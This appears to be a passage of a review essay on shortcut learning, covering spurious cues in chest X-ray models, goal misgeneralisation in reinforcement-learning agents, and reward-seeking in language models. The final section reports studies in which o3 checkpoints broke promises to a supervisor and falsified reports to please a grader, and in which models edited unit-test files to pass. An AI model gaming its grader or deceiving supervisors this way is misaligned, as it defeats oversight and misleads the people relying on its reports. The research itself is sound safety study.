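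They also showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in the other dataset, with AUCs of at least 0.949. But a cue helps in a new dataset only if it is linked to the label in the same way. In Dataset I, the beam passed from front to back in 26% of images from the COVID-19 collection and 40% of those from NIH. In Dataset II, the figures were 58% for the positive source and 5% for the negative one. A model that learned this link from one dataset would be misled in the other, however well it recognised the beam's direction.

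### Chest drains

Drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are a cue that may still be present at a new hospital. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set as having a drain or not.

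Drains were present in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. Its positive predictions were right 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without. The patients without drains most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

Testing at a second hospital could easily miss this problem. If both groups are compared with the same patients without the condition, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. With AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77, the overall AUC would be about 0.91 at a hospital where 80% of collapsed lungs had drains, and 0.89 where 70% did. It would be 0.77 in an emergency department that X-rayed everyone before treatment. The study's overall AUC is lower than this formula gives, so its comparison groups probably differed,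 but the example shows how treated patients can dominate the average.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested images from only one source, and untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence that models use drains as a cue. It reports that models were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, in both the NIH data and CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. This was also true of patients labelled as not having a collapsed lung, so severity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zech and colleagues had already warned that models using signs of common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

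More careful labels do not remove the drain as a cue. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some positive labels in the NIH data belong to patients who have already had treatment, so its researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. An outline confirms that the collapse is visible, but the image may still show a drain beside it.

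*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospitals also may not record the feature that matters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping images automatically by the network's internal features. Among the collapsed-lung cases, 17% of the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% of the group with few. The same method did not separate the important groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

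### Demographic cues at new hospitals

Networks can also infer a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections. They compared the share of ill patients whom a model missed across demographic groups. Between age groups, that share differed by up to 30 percentage points.

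They also tested how well a simple classifier could identify a patient's group from each model's internal features. Models whose features revealed more about the group tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples they report. This suggests that models use demographic cues but does not prove it, because a model can represent someone's age without using it in the diagnosis.

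Several training methods reduced the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall performance, but the improvement did not reliably hold at other hospitals. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, consistent with accuracy on the line. But across 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three more.

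One model trained on the Stanford X-rays to recognise healthy patients had almost the same error rate for women and men at Stanford. In Boston, the share of ill patients it called healthy was higher by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. An average over all patients would have hidden most of this difference.

When Yang and colleagues chose the models whose features revealed the least about a patient's group, those models had smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. But removing demographic information is not always right. Sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave says that inferring a higher risk of COVID-19 from old age is "not wrong per se". The concern is that a doctor expects the model's answer to come from signs of disease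 in the lungs.

A demographic gap can also persist at every site. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, consistently across five collections from different countries. The gaps were larger than those of radiologists. Researchers have to compare groups within each hospital to find such a gap, because a model's average performance may change little between hospitals.

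### Medical questions without the image

Recent models can answer written questions about medical images, so the wording of the question can be a cue. Testing on X-rays from another hospital does not remove this cue if the questions follow the same pattern.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from medical journals. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. They then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

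Part of the help came from the wrong answer options. When the researchers replaced all four with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20.0% without the image and rose to 90.9% with it. The original wrong options may have been typical alternatives to the right diagnosis, which would help a model guess what the image showed.

If a model answers a question correctly without the image, the text was enough for that question, but the model may still use images when it has them. Gu and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the fall as a sign that the model relied on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored at most 17%, so GPT-5 must have used many of the new images.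 The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, when answering six sets of image questions without the images. This measure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the text reveals. On Gu and colleagues' 175 questions, GPT-5 kept 57% of its accuracy without the image, but only 38% of its advantage over guessing.

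The paper's other experiment used a small text-only model trained on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays, without any of the images. On the held-out questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and its score was more than 10% higher than the radiologists' average. This result is harder to explain by luck than the paper's other finding. The held-out questions evidently shared enough patterns with the training questions for the model to do well without seeing the X-rays.

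What testers tell a model about a missing image can also affect its score. Asadi and colleagues removed the image and either asked GPT-5.1 the original question without mentioning the change, or told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse when asked to guess. When the missing image wasn't mentioned, models often described an image that did not exist. Testers who ask for a guess can therefore underestimate how well a model does from the text alone.

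*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares models with a text-only control. The control answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. Only three systems that received the X-rays did better, and the best scored 68.8%. When asked whether a finding was present, the control answered yes 92.6% of the time. The researchers also replaced X-rays with ones that made the opposite answer correct and counted how often each model changed its reply. A text-only model cannot change its reply in response to the swap because it does not receive the image.

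### What heat maps can and cannot show

A heat map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators altered the lungs, but often altered the markers and borders as well. These methods suggested cues to test, and the edits to markers and shoulders then gave more direct evidence that the models used them.

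A heat map shows where a model found information, but not what the information was. This is a serious limitation for hospital cues, since most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify NIH as its source. If a map highlights the lungs, the model may have detected pneumonia there, or it may have recognised how a particular hospital processes its images.

Even an accurate explanation cannot show whether a feature is a legitimate basis for the answer. If a map highlights a drain, someone has to know what drains are for to judge whether the model should rely on one. Oh and Jin argue that this knowledge has to come from outside the explanation.

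Explanations may also fail to reveal a cue that nobody suspects. According to the title of a 2022 paper by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, which Oh and Jin cite, explanations "may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation". Even if a map highlighted the right place, a clinician might not recognise a cue that people cannot see, such as whatever lets networks tell a patient's sex from a brain scan.

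Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for such cases. To check whether a model that detects fluid around the lungs relies on sex, it compares three models:

1. the model under examination
2. a model trained to detect fluid on data in which fluid is about equally common in women and men
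3. a model trained to predict sex

OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model across the whole test set. If the first model's ranking is closer to the sex model's than the balanced model's is, that suggests the first model relies on features linked to sex. The comparison with the balanced model is necessary because some regions may be useful for both tasks. Achara and colleagues report that their measures varied with the strength of the link in the training data, and that reducing the influence of the regions they identified could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group.

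The result is still a correlation between rankings, and two models can use the same region for different reasons. OSCAR needs a named attribute, labels for it and enough data to train the balanced model, though nobody has to mark where the cue is. It could not have discovered the drains unless someone had first thought to label them.

### Data that would expose each cue

Once researchers suspect a cue, they can look for patients in whom it no longer predicts the diagnosis.

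| Cue | What a new hospital changes | Data that would expose the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital of origin | The link between hospital and disease disappears. | Separate scores for each training hospital, or test sets with equal disease rates |
| Side markers | The style of marker often changes. | Positive and negative X-rays with the same markers |
| Shoulder position | The link may remain. | X-rays of all patients in one fixed position |
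| Chest drain | The link remains wherever doctors use drains. | Untreated patients, and patients with a drain whose lung has re-expanded |
| Age, sex or race | The model can still infer the attribute, but its link with disease may change. | Error rates for each group at each hospital |
| Wording of a question | Nothing, if the questions follow the same pattern. | The same question and options with two images that have different correct answers |

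Several of these tests don't require data from a new hospital. Zech and colleagues' pooled test data already contained the evidence, which appeared once they scored the two hospitals separately. Reliance on drains is harder to test, because a collection made up mostly of treated patients may contain too few untreated ones for a precise result.

Better training data can also prevent some of the problem. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each hospital supply both positive and negative cases. Researchers can then check for specific cues that remain. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, that property predicts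 the label. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular early collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

X-raying every patient in the same position is the hardest of these conditions to arrange. Very ill patients may be unable to stand, so a study that X-rayed everyone standing would leave them out. X-raying everyone lying down would include them, but researchers would have to plan this before collecting the images, because archived X-rays were taken in whichever position the staff chose for each patient.

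## Trained agents: which shifts expose the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by giving it a numerical reward that depends on what its actions achieve. Over many attempts, an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

An agent can earn its reward in an unintended way, just as a classifier can label cows correctly by detecting grass. Pursuing a proxy goal earns about as much reward in training as pursuing the intended goal, but calls for different behaviour elsewhere. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so an agent has the goal of reaching a coin if it goes to the coin wherever the coin is, whether or not its network represents that aim.

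### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Collecting it ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

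The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

If the test had used thousands of new levels but left the coin at the end, the unfamiliar platforms and enemies would have tested the agent's skill. But an agent that only ran right would have collected the coin on every level it survived, and scored as well as an agent that sought the coin. Varied training levels didn't help either, because the coin was always in the same place.

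Even on levels with a moved coin, the coin count can make an agent seem to be pursuing the coin, because an agent running right sometimes hits it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

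Making the coin invisible gives a better baseline. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their own CoinRun agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. The agents of Langosco and colleagues missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would, so the coin may have influenced them a little.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often in the test, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level. Their agents then collected coins anywhere in the level.

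An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training environment varies slightly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

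### Finding out which goal the agent has

An agent that runs past the coin is not pursuing the coin, but its behavior fits several other goals. Its goal might be to move right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. To distinguish between these two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

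The system also had a critic, a part that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and they did not discernibly change when the coin was shown or hidden. The critic and the part that chose actions had therefore learned different proxies, and only a test with an unusual wall could show this.

Sometimes the intended goal is unclear from the training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was the same for both goals.

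A proxy can also be a useful step towards the intended goal. In a fourth game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### Lost competence or another goal

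A low score in a new environment can also mean that the agent no longer knows what to do. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it.

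The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and kept losing reward, although it could observe the losses. In a separate test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralisation. The agent also lost more reward in that test, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned it 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues give an example from CoinRun, where changing the contrast of the agent's images can make it lose its competence without showing anything about its goal.

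To tell the two apart, a test has to record success at the proxy as well as at the intended goal. Imagine three agents, each playing 100 CoinRun levels with a moved coin:

| Agent | Collects the coin | Reaches the end without it | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Runs to the end | 40 | 52 | 8 |
| Seeks the coin but often gets stuck | 40 | 2 | 58 |

The second and third agents collect the same number of coins, so a test that recorded only coins could not distinguish them. The other two columns show that one is skilled but goes to the wrong place, while the other seeks the coin but can't reach it reliably. Hiding the coin would be another way to tell them apart, because the agent that runs to the end should still hit about 40 coins and the one that seeks the coin should hit fewer.

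Langosco and colleagues similarly counted the two failures separately. They recorded how often an agent neither got the coin nor reached the end on levels like those in training, and how often it reached the end without the coin on levels where the coin was placed at random. Measuring competence on familiar levels is reasonable when only the coin has moved. If the scenery or the enemies also changed, the agent's skill might not carry over, so a tester would also have to count how often agents neither get the coin nor reach the end on the new levels.

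Shah and colleagues include this condition in their definition of goal misgeneralisation. The agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit a different goal. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little more training or prompting would make it do the task well.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that does not require naming the proxy. It compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following fixed reactions to its immediate surroundings. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and about 7% for a mostly random path. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so in most cases a tester still has to guess the proxy and count how often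 the agent achieves it.

### Levels that distinguish the goals

Levels with a moved coin do for agents what conflict cases do for classifiers. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define them precisely. Let R be the intended goal and R′ a proxy. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and V_R(π, θ) is the average return it earns on level θ under goal R. (The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.)

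- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for R.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for R′ falls short of the best possible return under R by more than C.
- In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels met in use are C-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing.

A CoinRun level with the coin at the end is in effect non-distinguishing, because the best route to the end is also the best route to the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, an agent can pursue the proxy, reaching the end, and miss the reward, though it sometimes collects the coin by accident on the way.

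Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose that it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level. On each distinguishing level, let it be one that falls short of the best intended return by more than C.
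2. On non-distinguishing levels, this policy loses nothing, because what is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.
3. On a distinguishing level, it can lose at most 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.
4. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss there is more than βC.

With α and ε both 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in use. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, not that it will. Which policy an algorithm finds depends on what is easier for it to learn.

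The same arithmetic applies to a test. If 1% of the test levels are distinguishing, pursuing the proxy lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Suppose two CoinRun agents each survive 95% of levels, and collecting the coin counts as 1. One seeks the coin and scores 95%. The other runs to the end, misses the coin on every distinguishing level and scores about 94%. If each agent played its own 1,000 levels, the standard error of the difference would be about one percentage point, so the gap could easily be chance. If the agent that runs to the end survived 97% of levels instead, it would score about 96% and look better than the agent that seeks the coin.

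The scores would be 95% and 0% on the distinguishing levels alone. A tester would therefore learn more from ten such levels than from the other 990. As with worst-group accuracy, the tester has to suspect the proxy to know which levels to score separately.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a training method that finds distinguishing levels without anyone naming the proxy. It uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return that the agent earns:

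G(π, θ) = max_π′ V_R(π′, θ) − V_R(π, θ)

An adversary, which is another part of the training program, looks for the mix of levels Λ on which the agent's average regret is highest. The agent trains on those levels, and the adversary searches again. The aim is the minimax-regret policy, which solves:

min_π max_Λ G(π, Λ)

If an agent runs to the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary will supply more of these mazes until ignoring the cheese no longer earns a high return. Choosing levels with low returns would work less well, because it could select mazes where walls completely enclose the cheese. Every policy gets zero reward in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing about cheese by training there. Regret is also zero, so the adversary would not choose it.

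Whatever the proxy is, any policy within ε of the minimax-regret solution gets a return within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the mix it meets in use. This holds because the policy can observe which level it is on, so a single policy could in principle act optimally on every level and have no regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mix.

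Several conditions limit what this achieves in practice:

- The developer must be able to generate distinguishing levels, for example in a simulator. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the adversary has nothing to find.
- The reward must be correct on unusual levels as well as ordinary ones.
- The agent must be able to see everything relevant about the level. If two levels look alike but call for different actions, no policy can have zero regret on both, and the guarantee becomes weaker.
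- The search must come close to the worst mix of levels, and the training must come close to the best response.

The researchers tested the method in three games in which a mouse moves through a maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and scored the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly how large that share had to be before ordinary training produced agents that pursued the intended goal.

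| Game | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish in separate places | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the safe share varies between environments. Below these thresholds, ordinary agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and were good at achieving the proxy on distinguishing ones, which rules out a general loss of skill.

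The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. One stores levels with high regret and trains on them repeatedly, and another also makes small changes to the stored levels. With the cheese in the corner, all the versions tested succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, even 0.001%. With no distinguishing levels, a method could succeed only if its changes to the stored levels could create some, for instance by moving the cheese.

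However, the most advanced version used the true best return for each level, which the researchers calculated by solving the maze. Nobody can do that in a complex environment, so the practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has ever earned on the level. In the keys and chests game, an agent that collects too many keys seldom does well by chance on levels with few chests. Its best past return on those levels is therefore low, and its regret looks small when it is large. With this estimate, the method that changes levels did worse than ordinary training.

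A tester could use a similar search on a finished agent to look for levels where it falls furthest short of what is possible. This shortfall, or regret, could still be high because a level is too hard for the agent, so the tester would also have to record what the agent did instead.

### Colour, shape and earlier goals

The choice between a yellow gem and a red line was a single test of one agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same kind of test on a large scale. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The 12 training objects combined three colours with four shapes. In total, 108 agents trained on either one object or two in succession. Another 190 trained with a second object in the maze that earned no reward.

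An agent trained only on red crosses might have learned to look for red things, crosses, or both. Testing it in new mazes with a red cross could not show which. Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects, and in some pairs one object had the trained colour and the other had the trained shape. Adding an extra colour and two extra shapes gave them 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded whether the agent reached object A first, object B first, or neither within 200 steps.

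The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores identified the object that an agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects. On average, the agents tended to leave most objects alone, and recording only choices of A or B would have hidden this.

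Shape usually had more influence than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Colour also had more influence than shape in Langosco and colleagues' test with a yellow gem. A tester therefore cannot assume that shape will have more influence, even for networks of a similar type, and has to test the agent with the actual objects.

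Agents also kept goals from earlier training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, while its preference for the new feature stayed weak. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

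Brown and Young explain this with a mathematical model of how the preferences develop. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the object's value until it reaches a target, say 2, and divides the increase equally between the two features.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
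| Red diamonds only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Only 1 more is needed, so red and cross gain 0.5 each. The value of diamonds stays the same because the second stage never includes them. A red cross is then worth 2 both to this agent and to the one trained only on red crosses, so a test with only red crosses would not distinguish them. A maze with a blue cross and a red ring would, because this agent would prefer the ring and the other would have no preference.

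The full model lets features differ in strength and influence one another. When fitted to all 298 agents, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. The figure was 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training, and 87.1% for one that used both stages but ignored their order. These results come from one type of small network in simple mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of objects. In that setting, the earlier stages of training clearly help to predict what an agent will pursue, so a tester who knows the training history should include objects from every stage, not only the last.

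## Language models: separating the intended goal from the grader's approval

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, using rewards from what researchers call a grader. For a coding task, the grader is often a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the model's code gives the right outputs. For other tasks, it may be a second model that scores the answer.

A model can earn a high reward by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader will approve and producing that. Both lead to the same output as long as the grader approves the intended result. CoinRun had the same ambiguity, but a tester could resolve it by moving the coin away from the wall. Removing the grader is much harder, because every training task and every scored test has one.

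Approval also predicts reward better than the intended result does. Suppose the grader approves the intended result in 97% of training tasks and something else in the other 3%. A model that perfectly predicts what the grader will approve, and produces it, earns the reward every time, while one that always produces the intended result earns it 97% of the time. Training would favour the model that aims for approval, just as ordinary training favoured the classifier that used only the ground.

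### Reward-seeking and reward-hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The term "grader" also covers test graders and monitors that watch a model in use.

Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

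| | Behaves as intended | Hacks the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons about reward** | A model could rig its code to pass the unit tests, but expects a grader to catch this and solves the task properly. | A model concludes that rigging the code would earn more reward, and does so. |
| **Does not reason about reward** | A model solves the task as asked. | A boat in a racing game spins in circles because this earns points. |

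An ordinary test can catch the two cases on the right if someone notices the odd behaviour, but it cannot distinguish the two on the left because both models produce the same correct code.

A model sometimes, but not always, writes down that it is thinking about its grader. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such actions without mentioning the grader.

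### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for deception), therefore changed what a model believes about its grader and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. This is a counterfactual test, like replacing the grass in a picture of a cow, but it changes a belief instead of an image.

The researchers instilled the belief through synthetic document fine-tuning. An AI model writes thousands of memos, news articles and academic papers that treat a claim as true, and the model under study trains on them. The documents describe what the grader and other parties prefer, but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model could simply imitate it. Stating the belief in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do whatever it thinks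 the tester wants.

Most of the experiments concern harmless choices of Python coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If a model learns that the grader prefers single quotes and starts using them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like single quotes too. This problem arose in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

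The final method trains two copies of the model. One learns that the grader prefers single quotes and the leadership prefers double quotes, and the other learns the reverse.

| What the model follows | Copy 1: grader prefers single quotes | Copy 2: grader prefers double quotes | Gap in use of single quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | Single | Double | +100 points |
| The leadership | Double | Single | −100 points |
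| Its own habit | Single | Single | 0 |

In general, for a feature f, a grader G and an opposing party D:

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

The researchers often convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the released model.

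The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three choices of style and two directions. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents.

On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly favored the grader as training went on. Gaps between pairs that left out the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other evaluations.

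Højmark and colleagues then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but then needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
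| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken more promises in the second row than in the first. The late checkpoint broke fewer, and the same pattern appeared in an evaluation that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports. Someone who tested only the copy in the second row would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have concluded that it was honest.

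The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finished tasks did not make an honest model dishonest and barely changed its behaviour. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed it much more. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because both contained so much about honesty. Comparing the two copies with each other is therefore more informative than comparing either one with the original.

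### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and training had shifted it towards users.

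They also tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit-test files. For one choice of style on the short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the one that edited tests. The synthetic documents never mentioned test files, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than how to edit tests.

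The gap might have risen during o3's training because later checkpoints remembered the documents better. The flat gaps between the other parties do not rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined memory and longer reasoning separately and concluded that neither adequately explains the rise.

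A more charitable reading is that the model may have treated the grader as better evidence of what the company really wants, since the documents describe a grader that contradicts the company's leadership. One transcript counts against this reading. In it, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that an honest answer would fail the unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. But the researchers chose that transcript for display, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

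They list other limits. The evidence of a rise comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the model in unintended ways. They also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, so if it finds nothing in a new model, the cause could be a poor set of documents.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or Olmo may not have learned from the new documents. The o3 result is evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but until someone replicates it on another training run, it is little evidence of how often that happens.

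### Why more varied training may not remove the cue

The usual remedy for a proxy goal is more varied training. This worked in CoinRun because agents lost reward if they ignored the coin after it was moved. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will approve loses no reward in any environment, so adding more environments doesn't help. Searching for levels with high regret would not help either, because regret measured in the grader's reward is zero for a model that always gets the grader's approval.

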